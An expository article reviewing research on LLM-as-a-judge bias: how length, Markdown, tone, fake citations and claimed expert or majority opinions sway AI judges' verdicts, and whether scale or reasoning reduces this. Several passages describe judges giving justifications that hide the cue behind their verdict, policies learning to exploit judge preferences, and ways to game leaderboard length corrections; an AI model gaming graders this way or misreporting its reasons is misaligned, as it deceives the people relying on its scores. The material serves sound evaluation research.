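# Do larger models and explicit reasoning make AI judges less swayed by style?

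## Language-model judges, style cues and how their influence is measured

A language-model judge is a large language model that someone asks to grade text, usually text that another language model wrote. Developers turn to judges when they need marks for thousands of answers to open-ended requests ("explain this error message", "draft a letter to my landlord"), where no answer key exists and human graders are slow and expensive. They put the request, the answer and some grading instructions into a prompt and take what the model generates as the mark. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, condense the arrangement into one line:

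E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to grade, C is the context around it (instructions, examples, earlier conversation), and ⊕ joins the two into one prompt. The language model P generates the evaluation E from this prompt. E can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. Any part of the prompt can influence E, even if it is irrelevant to the quality of x.

A language-model judge's verdict can change with the length, tone, formatting or framing of an answer even when the substance stays the same. Many people expect this influence to shrink as models grow larger, or when a model reasons before it scores. Testing that expectation takes care, because a judge can appear to ignore style on common measures when it is only accurate or consistent.

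Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto now rely on language-model judges to score models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a leaderboard with 805 instructions. The model under evaluation and a fixed baseline model both answer each instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Arena-Hard-Auto, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), works in much the same way on 500 harder prompts and costs about $20 per model. Its prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

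Safety teams also use judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 models decide which of two answers was safer, on 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other harms. A judge's scores can also serve as the reward for training another model, called the policy. The policy then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including stylistic features.

In pairwise judging, the model chooses the better of two answers, sometimes with the option of a tie. In pointwise judging, it scores a single answer. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) prefer pairwise judging for most of their tests because, they argue, a single answer's score shifts easily with context when there is no reference answer. In pairwise judging, however, some models favour the answer shown first and others the one shown second. Arena-Hard therefore shows the judge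 each pair twice, with the order swapped.

### Cues in the text and cues around it

In one example from Ye and colleagues, two answers both give the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1) as 11. One sets out the multiplication neatly, and the other explains it more loosely. Suppose a judge prefers the neat answer but switches to the loose one after another model, instructed to add no new information, pads it with redundant sentences. The padding has changed the wording of the loose answer but not its mathematics.

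A style cue is a feature of a text or its presentation, such as padding, that can change while the substance stays the same. A judge's style susceptibility is how much its verdicts change when only a style cue changes.

The usual cues in the text itself are length, tone and formatting. Researchers have also tested invented citations and closing offers of further help. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* counts emojis and rates an answer's sentiment on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

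Other cues are placed around the answers without changing their text. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds, after the two answers, a claim that 90% of people believe one of them is better. Ye and colleagues replace an answer's anonymous label with the name of a well-known model. A claimed source can be a cue in the text, such as an invented book reference inside an answer, or a cue around it, such as a label crediting the answer to GPT-4.

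The wording of the judge's question can also affect its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) collects verdicts on the same response under conservative, neutral and permissive decision rules, and treats a verdict that stays the same under all three as more robust. But a borderline response may rightly fail a conservative rule and pass a permissive one, so some changes in verdict occur because the judge is following its instructions.

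Whoever runs the judge also writes the prompt, so they can delete names and vote counts from it or randomise the order of the answers. Length and tone are part of the answer itself, so changing them requires rewriting it. This complicates experiments, because an edit meant to change only the style may change the content too.

### Three things called reasoning

Studies of judges use the word "reasoning" for quite different things, and their results do not transfer freely from one to another.

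Sometimes the judge gives its verdict and then writes an explanation. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. It may still correctly describe the reasons for the verdict, or it may be a rationalization that cites merits of the text to justify a verdict that a cue produced.

Some prompts tell the judge to reason before giving a verdict, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Arena-Hard's prompt, for example, tells the judge to write its own solution to the user's request before comparing the two answers. Because the reasoning comes first, it can change the verdict. The verdict may still not follow from the reasoning, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check whether each critique supports its verdict.

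In the most recent systems, developers train models to reason through reinforcement learning. They give a model problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics or code, and reward it for reaching the right answer. The model learns to write out long reasoning, with false starts and corrections, before it answers. A judge built on such a model reasons without a special prompt. Developers can also train a model on judging itself by rewarding it for correct verdicts.

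A "reasoning judge" is a model that reasons before giving its verdict, whether it was prompted or trained to do so. A study of explanations written after the verdict can show whether they accurately describe the basis for that verdict, but not whether reasoning makes the judge less swayed by style.

### Measures of accuracy and influence

For pair *i* of *n* pairs of answers, *y*ᵢ is the judge's verdict on the original pair, *ŷ*ᵢ is its verdict after a cue is added to one of the answers, and *r*ᵢ is the correct verdict. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false.

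Accuracy before the cue = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*y*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ]

Accuracy after the cue = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*ŷ*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ]

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a reference verdict, which comes from a known right answer or from human votes. Comparing a judge with human votes can hide the influence of style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A judge could agree closely with the human labels on that dataset by recognising apologies rather than assessing safety.

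Robustness rate = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*y*ᵢ = *ŷ*ᵢ]

One measure is the share of verdicts that stay the same after a cue is added. It is easy to compute because it needs no reference verdict, but it also picks up noise. Ye and colleagues ran their judges at a setting that makes output partly random, so they also recorded how often a judge repeated its own verdict when nothing had changed. On pairs from preference datasets, GPT-4-Turbo repeated its verdict 85.6% of the time and kept it 84.6% of the time after a fake citation was added to an answer, so the citation had little measurable effect beyond the noise. On factual questions, by contrast, the same judge repeated its verdict 99.0% of the time but kept it only 65.3% of the time after an emotional rewrite.

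The robustness rate also depends on which answer receives the cue. Robustness generally fell when Ye and colleagues gave the better answer an emotional tone, and tended to rise when they gave the worse answer that tone. The judges mostly penalized the tone, and penalizing an answer that is already losing doesn't change the verdict.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant use two measures that show the direction of a cue's influence. In a tie test, the judge compares a text with a copy that adds only the cue, so the correct verdict is always a tie.

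Net win rate = 100 × (wins for the copy with the cue − wins for the original) / *n*

If the copy wins 60 comparisons out of 100, the original wins 10 and the judge calls 30 ties, the net win rate is +50. A score of +100 means the copy always wins, and −100 means it always loses. The ideal score is zero. A judge that never calls a tie but splits its votes evenly also scores zero, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant accept that as unbiased. Among the cues they tested this way is an apology placed before an otherwise unchanged answer.

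Their other measure is closer to how people use judges. Two models, A and B, answer the same prompts, and the judge's verdicts determine each model's win rate. The researchers then add the cue to all of A's answers and measure how much A's win rate changes. They do the same for B and average the two changes.

Win-rate shift = ½ × [(A's win rate with the cue on A − A's original win rate) + (B's win rate with the cue on B − B's original win rate)]

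Flips in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a small shift can hide many changed verdicts. This hardly affects a leaderboard, which uses only the total, but it matters a good deal to someone who acts on single verdicts, such as whether a particular answer is safe to show.

Work on judges' written explanations adds two measures. The verdict shift rate is how much verdicts change when a cue is swapped between two answers, and the cue acknowledgement rate is the share of justifications that name the cue as a reason.

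### When a robust judge is a bad judge

A judge's robustness and accuracy can differ widely. In an invented example, two judges, P and Q, each compare 100 pairs of answers where one answer is clearly correct to an expert. The experimenter then adds a cue to the worse answer in every pair and runs both judges again.

| Outcome over 100 pairs | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after the cue | 58 | 80 |
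| Right before, wrong after | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong before, right after | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong before and after | 38 | 8 |
| Accuracy before the cue | 62% | 92% |
| Accuracy after the cue | 58% | 80% |
| Robustness rate | 96% | 88% |

Choosing a judge by robustness rate would favor Judge P over Judge Q, but 38 of P's 96 unchanged verdicts are wrong both with and without the cue. The cue sways Q three times as often, yet Q still gives 22 more correct verdicts than P when the cue is present.

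*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports how often a judge gives the same verdict after a change, and how often its verdict is correct both before and after the change. When the style changed, GPT-4o kept its verdict on 95.5% of items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 95.1%, but GPT-4o was correct both times on 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 93.7%. The two measures differed most for GPT-4o-mini when the two answers swapped places. It kept its verdict on 80.9% of items but was correct both times on only 61.0%.

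Consistent scores on repeated runs, with no style cue added, do not show that a judge is reliable either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores over three runs on 97.3% of items, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores tracked human ratings less well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges over 100 categories of harmful behaviour and found no clear tendency for their verdicts to be more accurate where they agreed more.

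The same confusion can also make a good judge look less swayed by style than it is. Suppose each judge internally marks both answers out of ten, and the cue adds half a point to the worse answer for every judge. A correct verdict then flips only if the better answer led by less than half a point. Judge P had 4 correct verdicts that close, and Judge Q had 12. A third judge, R, starts with 95 correct verdicts, of which only 3 were that close. R ends with an accuracy of 92% and a robustness rate of 97%, the best of the three on both measures. The cue shifts R's marks by as much as it shifts P's and Q's, but R marks good and bad answers further apart, so half a point rarely changes its verdict.

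If a larger judge keeps more of its verdicts than a smaller one when style cues are added, it may weigh style less, or it may weigh style just as much but see fewer pairs as close in quality. Ye and colleagues found that cues changed verdicts more on preference datasets than on factual questions. They similarly suggest that the factual pairs had wider gaps in quality, which a cue seldom closed.

Which explanation holds matters when comparing two strong models, because their answers are nearly equal and the half point again decides the outcome on close pairs. For ranking models of very different quality, R is enough, because there are in fact fewer wrong verdicts.

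The tie test avoids much of this problem because it sets the gap in quality to zero for every judge. But a judge may detect that the two texts are the same and return a tie for that reason. This is probably why Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found many judges unaffected by the order of near-identical texts but much more affected by order in real pairs. Another way to distinguish the two explanations would be to compare accuracy before and after the cue is added, using only pairs of similar difficulty for each judge.

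### Longer answers often say more

Length is the most studied cue and the hardest to isolate. A longer answer usually has room for an example, caveat or step that a shorter one leaves out. A judge that prefers the longer answer may be rewarding this extra content, as a careful human grader would.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality behind a win rate into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer. They estimated information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how hard the answer's text is to predict from the request. Then they had GPT-4 compare altered answers with ordinary ones. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary answers, and concise ones less often. But when they repeated the same answer three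 times, which triples the length and adds no information, its win rate fell below the 50% that an unaltered answer would get. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost.

GPT-4 was therefore not simply counting words. This is only partly reassuring, because an answer that contains the same text three times is more obviously flawed than one that is skilfully padded. Hu and colleagues also report a case in which GPT-4 chose a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while human voters chose the short answer.

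A cleaner design edits the text while keeping the facts fixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) pairs each of 50 base answers with an expansion that elaborates without adding facts. It also uses pairs in which the longer answer is more complete. A judge that assesses only quality should prefer the complete answers and show no preference for the expansions. Three of the judges picked the complete answer in 100%, 88% and 100% of cases, so they could detect when a longer answer added content. The same three also favoured the expansions that added no facts, by 0.40, 0.44 and 0.24 on a measure where zero means no preference.

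Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that previous studies of verbosity lengthened answers in ways that could also have changed their quality. To avoid this, they had a model rephrase each answer at greater length without changing its meaning.

### Style control in Arena-Hard

Leaderboards cannot edit every answer they receive. They estimate the influence of style statistically instead, from verdicts they already have.

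Arena-Hard starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of many contests into a strength for each player. Every model gets a strength β, and the difference between two strengths gives the probability that one beats the other. Style control adds a term for the difference in style:

Probability that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The four *z* terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their density of headers, bold text and lists. Each γ shows how strongly its feature is associated with winning. A logistic regression finds the β and γ values that best fit the recorded verdicts, and the leaderboard ranks models by β alone, as if they all wrote in the same style.

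The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, (length_A − length_B)/(length_A + length_B), which the method then normalises. Before normalisation, answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) get a value of about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens get 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Li and colleagues chose this formula over the one in Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, the forerunner of their method. That formula divides the raw difference by its usual spread.

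To test whether the correction works, Li and colleagues took single models and changed only the instructions about style. When told to explain everything in as much detail as possible, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 44.5 to 53.5 on the uncorrected leaderboard. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, below the ordinary version's 41.7. Style control also narrowed the range of scores across all five versions of the model, from 37.5–53.5 to 34.9–41.7. The version told to use as much formatting as possible fell from second place to last after the correction, either because heavy formatting made its answers worse or because the regression overcorrected for style.

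AlpacaEval's length correction produced similar results. Dubois and colleagues found that a GPT-4 model's uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be verbose. The correction narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. A developer could have exploited the correction by truncating the answers on which a model does badly, because the regression would have attributed the losses to length and raised the corrected win rate. To prevent this, they added a mild penalty on the length coefficient, which makes the regression attribute such losses to the model first.

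The deeper limit is that these regressions use existing verdicts without altering the answers being judged. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied style control to human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, and they acknowledge that length may correlate with real quality in ways their analysis misses. Their example is a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. A judge that rewards padding can therefore have the same length coefficient as one that rewards worked explanations. Distinguishing between them requires editing answers while keeping their content fixed.

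## Why capability or reasoning might help, and why it might not

A judge may favour longer answers because it assesses content poorly and uses length as a hint about quality, or because its training taught it to favour length for its own sake. Economists make a similar distinction between theories of hiring discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains that Phelps (1972) modelled an employer who has only a noisy signal of each worker's productivity and so also uses group identity to estimate it. Becker (1957) modelled an employer who dislikes hiring from one group even though its workers are equally productive. A more precise signal shrinks the gap between groups in Phelps's model but not in Becker's.

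People who expect larger or reasoning judges to be less swayed by style are in effect assuming that judges use style the way the employer in Phelps's model uses group identity, as a proxy for quality they can't measure well.

### Length as a hint about quality

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that grade speech, uses the term "shortcut learning" for judgments that follow an easily observed property more than the quality they are supposed to measure. Such shortcuts often work on ordinary answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges marked answers against a rubric, a list of the points a good answer covers. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, and the median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. Length was a sign of completeness in those comparisons, but not between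 the two models that wrote the answers, since one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other's and their average scores were nearly the same (0.868 and 0.875).

A judge that can tell which points an answer covers has less reason to rely on the answer's length. There is good evidence that stronger models can do this, at least on questions with known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models solve problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, and then judge pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. Models that were better at solving the problems tended to be better at judging the answers, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in programming.

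A small model shows how much less a more precise judge needs the cue. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real judge. Let *Q* be an answer's true quality and *C* a cue such as length. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The judge registers *C* exactly, because length is easy to see, but it gets only a blurred view of quality:

S = Q + noise, where the noise has variance *v* and is unrelated to *Q* and *C*

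The judge's task is to combine *S* and *C* into the estimate of *Q* with the smallest average squared error. It can start from the cue alone. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, the best guess is 0.5*C*, which leaves a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 in quality unexplained. The judge then corrects this guess using *S*. The difference *S* − 0.5*C* contains real quality, with variance 0.75, and noise, with variance *v*, so the judge should move its guess by the share of the difference that is real:

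k = 0.75 / (0.75 + v)

Estimate of Q = 0.5C + k(S − 0.5C) = kS + 0.5(1 − k)C

The weight on the cue is therefore 0.5(1 − *k*). Reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.1 raises *k* from 0.43 to 0.88 and lowers the cue's weight from 0.29 to 0.06.

With these weights, padding an answer by one unit of length without improving it adds 0.29 to the noisy judge's mark and 0.06 to the precise judge's. The precise judge also spreads good and bad answers further apart, because its weight on *S* is higher. Dividing each judge's weight on length by its weight on *S* shows that a unit of padding makes up for 0.67 units of missing quality with the noisy judge, but only 0.07 with the precise one.

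As long as nobody tampers with the cue, using it lowers the noisy judge's average squared error from 0.50 to 0.43. It lowers the precise judge's error only from 0.091 to 0.088.

### A preference learned in training

Now suppose that developers train the judge on verdicts that gave extra credit for the cue itself. Its target is no longer *Q* but *Q* + λ*C*, where λ is the amount of credit beyond what quality justifies. Because the judge registers *C* exactly, its best estimate of the new target is the old estimate plus λ*C*:

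Weight on the cue = λ + 0.5v / (0.75 + v)

As the noise shrinks, the second term goes to zero and the weight tends to λ. With λ at 0.3, the numbers are:

| Noise variance | Weight on *S* | Weight on the cue, no learned preference | Weight on the cue, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

Cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.1 removes about four-fifths of the cue's weight when there is no learned preference, but only about two-fifths when the learned preference λ is 0.3. Reducing the variance further has little additional effect.

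In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) study how real judges might acquire such a preference. They examined 2,500 of the human choices that developers use to train reward models, which give an answer a numerical score. When only one of two answers had a structured format, such as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. They chose the answer with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

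Those answers may have been better, so the researchers also rewrote answers to strengthen one cue at a time, and collected new choices from people and models. On these pairs, the cues had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. General-purpose judges had the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the stronger cue loses, the average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing such answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The gap shrank without any increase in model size, as one would expect if a good part of it had come from λ.

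*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the closest real counterpart to the two-part model. The team trained preference models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, using readers' votes as the correct verdicts. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer but on only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. More training raised accuracy on the second group without lowering it on the first. With more data and larger models, the models' choices tended to correlate less with length, but still more than the votes did.

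A model that predicted the votes perfectly would reproduce their correlation with length. That correlation isn't λ, because the longer answers may really be better, as with the Chatbot Arena votes. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reversed which of two answers was longer and had human graders choose again, but it also could not separate a preference for length from a preference for better answers.

In an older comparison, size and training also had opposite effects. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) found that models with 13 billion parameters relied less on trivial patterns than models with 7 billion, and that training models to follow instructions increased this reliance by a smaller amount. However, it measured the models' internal attention to words rather than any verdicts.

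### Cues that only a stronger judge detects

Any judge can register length. Recognising a subtle compliment, or the manner of an expert, takes more skill, and here better perception can make a judge more susceptible. Suppose the judge in the illustration perceives quality perfectly but perceives the cue through noise with variance *w*. By the same steps as before, the cue's weight is

λ × 0.75 / (0.75 + w)

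With λ at 0.3, the weight is 0.13 when *w* is 1 and 0.26 when *w* is 0.1. A judge too weak to detect the cue gives it no weight.

Larger models have shown this tendency on other tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes questions about whether someone was right to take a bet. The worked examples in the prompt had correct answers, but in all of them good bets had won and bad bets had lost. Smaller models missed both the task and this accidental pattern, and answered more or less at random. Larger models could pick up the pattern, and they became consistently wrong on bets that broke it. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) likewise found larger models more likely to exploit shortcuts in a prompt, sometimes after a single example.

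Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted subtler shortcuts in training data. For instance, they rewrote reviews so that formal language went with high ratings and casual language with low ones, then tested the models on reviews with the link reversed. Larger models were not reliably more robust. In all these experiments, the researchers created the misleading pattern themselves and tested models that are now two or more generations old. The results therefore make the argument plausible but don't show how often a modern judge behaves this way.

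### Reasoning as a check on the answer

Written reasoning can make a judge's view of quality less noisy when assessing an answer involves working something out. For example, a judge that recalculates a dot product doesn't need to treat neat layout as a sign that the result is right. Reasoning might also reduce the influence of a learned preference for longer answers, if the judge has been instructed to disregard length and notices that an answer is merely longer.

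Chen and colleagues tested the checking argument on a judge's bias towards its own answers, using cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of such cases in mathematics. Stronger models generally did this more often than weaker ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers. Reasoning before the verdict lowered the rate, and models trained for long reasoning had the lowest rates. The relative improvement was greater in mathematics and programming than on factual questions. One likely explanation is that reasoning lets a judge redo a calculation but can't supply a fact it never learned.

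The 86% also shows that the illustration is generous in treating the judge's errors as random. A judge that misunderstands a problem when solving it will probably misunderstand it again when grading, and a more capable judge may make the same mistake more confidently.

Strong models may also do some of this checking without writing it down. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the reasoning step, most judges became less consistent on clear-cut comparisons. On difficult ones, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. Consistency is not the same as resistance to style, but the result suggests that reasoning adds less when the judge is already strong.

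### Reasoning in support of a first impression

Reasoning can also supply arguments for a verdict the judge already favored. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that judges sometimes start with one verdict and reason their way to the other, but on at most 5.5% of pairs. Such reversals would be rare if reasoning only justified first impressions, but also if it tested them and they were mostly right.

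Two other studies are more directly relevant. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports cases where a label shifted the verdict but the justification cited the content of the answers. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe models that start with an independent assessment, then gradually change their criteria to fit a claimed majority opinion.

Judges can be misled even when they gather their own evidence, which suggests that poor perception isn't the whole problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to run code, query databases and inspect files, and asked them whether another AI system had completed a task. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's earlier one. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's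 correct verdicts.

Three models compared the judges' records with and without the note. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges. The three models found that in 67–75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented support for the note.

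A judge should give an expert's opinion some weight when it can't settle the matter itself, but these judges often already had. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%, although it gave the judge no new evidence. Most of those reversals therefore look more like a learned habit of deference than poor perception. However, the instruction also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

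The two Claude judges reversed more correct verdicts when they investigated for longer, while the open-weight judges reversed fewer. Longer investigation may not have caused the deference, because difficult cases may take longer to investigate and also produce verdicts that are easier to overturn. Brown and colleagues also note that they cannot separate the effects of capability and model family with only four judges.

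### Predictions for larger and reasoning judges

If perception error and learned preference both matter, larger judges and reasoning judges should improve most where they can check the answers. Wang, Lou and colleagues similarly expect reasoning to anchor a judge to the facts "when objective verification is possible". Many tasks can only be partly checked. Chen and colleagues give the example of a persuasive essay, where a judge can verify the factual claims and logical steps but not the style of argument.

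Gains should be smaller on questions of taste and values, because there is less to calculate and the human verdicts used in training are more likely to reflect a liking for the style cue. The results in *WorldPM* fit this prediction. Larger models improved with training on tests with right answers and on tests with deliberately flawed responses, but no size of model improved steadily on tests of subjective preference. This was partly because some of the human and GPT-4 verdicts in the subjective tests favoured length and formatting. After a statistical correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on subjective preference too.

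Errors are also harder to define on matters of taste. If readers like lists, a judge that favours lists may be assessing quality correctly. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore ask whether a judge chooses the answer with the stylistic cues about as often as people do, rather than whether it splits its choices evenly. That standard works less well for judging harm, because an apology may please readers without making dangerous instructions safer.

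The cues may not all weaken together, because each has its own λ and some are harder to detect than others. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with the majority of people on about 15% of pairs when the cue was structure, and on more than 50% when it was vagueness or jargon.

A cue's influence can appear to grow as a judge's perception improves. Suppose training has given a judge a bias against length (λ = −0.3), but longer answers still tend to be better. When the noise variance is 1, the two effects almost cancel, and the judge looks neutral because the cue's weight is only −0.01. When the noise variance falls to 0.1, the weight is −0.24, and the judge penalizes long answers.

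## Larger and smaller judges compared on length and formatting

An early experiment gave good reason to expect that stronger judges would resist padding. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers containing numbered lists from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then placed the rephrased list in front of the original, so the answer made each point twice. A judge failed this "repetitive list" test if it preferred the padded answer.

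Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). Even with so few answers, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. A bias towards its own text doesn't explain GPT-4's lower failure rate either, because GPT-4 had written the padding and such a bias would have made it fail more often.

Other results in the same paper also favored GPT-4. It agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time. When two similar answers swapped places, it kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases, compared with 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Claude-v1. GPT-4 was the most capable of the three judges, the most consistent, and by far the hardest to fool with padding, so it was natural to expect the next generation to be even harder to fool.

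However, a list that makes every point twice has an obvious flaw, as do the answers that Hu and colleagues repeated three times. GPT-4 could pass by detecting the repetition, even if it otherwise favored long answers. The test also counts only errors in favor of the longer answer, so a judge that always chose the shorter one would have scored perfectly.

### Six judges and twelve biases

Ye and colleagues widened the comparison in 2024 to six judges and 12 biases. Their framework, CALM, uses a language model to alter an answer according to written rules, then checks whether the judge's verdict changes. The more advanced models did well overall but still had significant biases on particular tasks.

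GPT-4-Turbo resisted a fake citation but was swayed by an emotional rewrite, so a strong judge's resistance to one cue is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Zheng and colleagues' padding test could not have revealed this weakness to emotional language.

CALM's length test was also fairly easy. Ye and colleagues ran it on 500 questions from mathematics and science datasets, where a judge that can work out the answer has little need to consider response length. They did not test formatting.

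### Markdown and plain prose

Chat models usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text, lists and code. *Judging the Judges* tested whether judges favour it. For each of 50 questions, judges compared a Markdown answer with a plain-prose answer that had the same content, so the expected verdict was a tie. The score runs from −1, when prose always wins, to +1, when Markdown always wins.

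The paper's first version put this preference between 0.76 and 0.92 for its five judges. But the Markdown answer always came first, so a judge that tended to choose the first answer would also have appeared to prefer Markdown. A later version expanded the test set from 225 to 375 pairs. The additions included the same 50 pairs in reverse order, and averaging the results from both orders gave a range of 0.10 to 0.76.

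GPT-4o now had the lowest score, 0.10. If its original verdicts stood, it must have scored about −0.56 or lower when the prose came first, meaning it mostly chose whichever answer came first. Yet the judges had shown almost no preference for either position when the two answers were identical (0.04 at most). Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant saw the same contrast between near-identical texts and real pairs. A check with identical answers therefore cannot rule out an order effect when the answers differ in style.

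The preference for Markdown remained large in three of the other four judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Markdown version every time on mathematics questions, but scored only +0.25 and 0.00 on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Part of the preference for Markdown may be reasonable, because putting each step on its own line makes a calculation easier to follow but doesn't do the same for a short story. The scores don't measure how strongly a careful human reader would prefer Markdown on the same pairs.

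### A scoring error in the length test

The length results in *Judging the Judges* also changed between versions. In 16 of the 50 pairs meant to add length without adding facts, the "expansion" was shorter than the original. The first version scored these expansions as if they were longer. It reported that all five judges preferred concise answers, and presented this as a sign that judges' biases change as models develop.

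The later version scored each pair by which text was actually longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for length went from −0.24 to +0.40, Llama 3.3 70B's from −0.20 to +0.44, and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.76 to −0.12.

The two sets of scores make it possible to work out where the preference came from. Let *G* be the net preference for the longer text in the 34 genuine expansions, and *F* the net preference for the longer text in the 16 failed ones, both as a share of all 50 pairs. The first version gave *F* the wrong sign:

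First version's score = G − F

Later version's score = G + F

If the verdicts stayed the same, *F* is half the difference between the two scores. For all three judges, that is 0.32, or exactly 16 out of 50. Each judge chose the longer text in every failed expansion. This leaves *G* at +0.08 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.

When the expansion was actually longer, the Gemini and Llama judges were close to neutral, and Claude mostly preferred the shorter answer. In the other 16 pairs, the expansion came out shorter and had probably lost some content, so the judges may have been right to choose the longer text. The later version's evidence that judges prefer empty elaboration is therefore much weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

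### Length and verdicts in 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made a much larger comparison and found that length hardly influenced the judges. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, using 2,391 pairs of answers with expert human verdicts. No judge had a verbosity bias above 0.011. They suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models, but warn that they used only one set of judging instructions and one measure.

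They measure the Pearson correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict. A correlation of 1 would mean the verdicts rise in perfect proportion to the difference in length, and 0 would mean there is no linear relationship. The answers are ordinary, unpadded ones from different models, and they differ in quality as well as length.

This larger group includes all five judges from *Judging the Judges*, which allows a direct comparison. The two preference columns below come from the later version of that paper and use a scale from −1 to +1. The Markdown scores are averages over the paper's five topics.

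| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer text | Length correlation in Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 |

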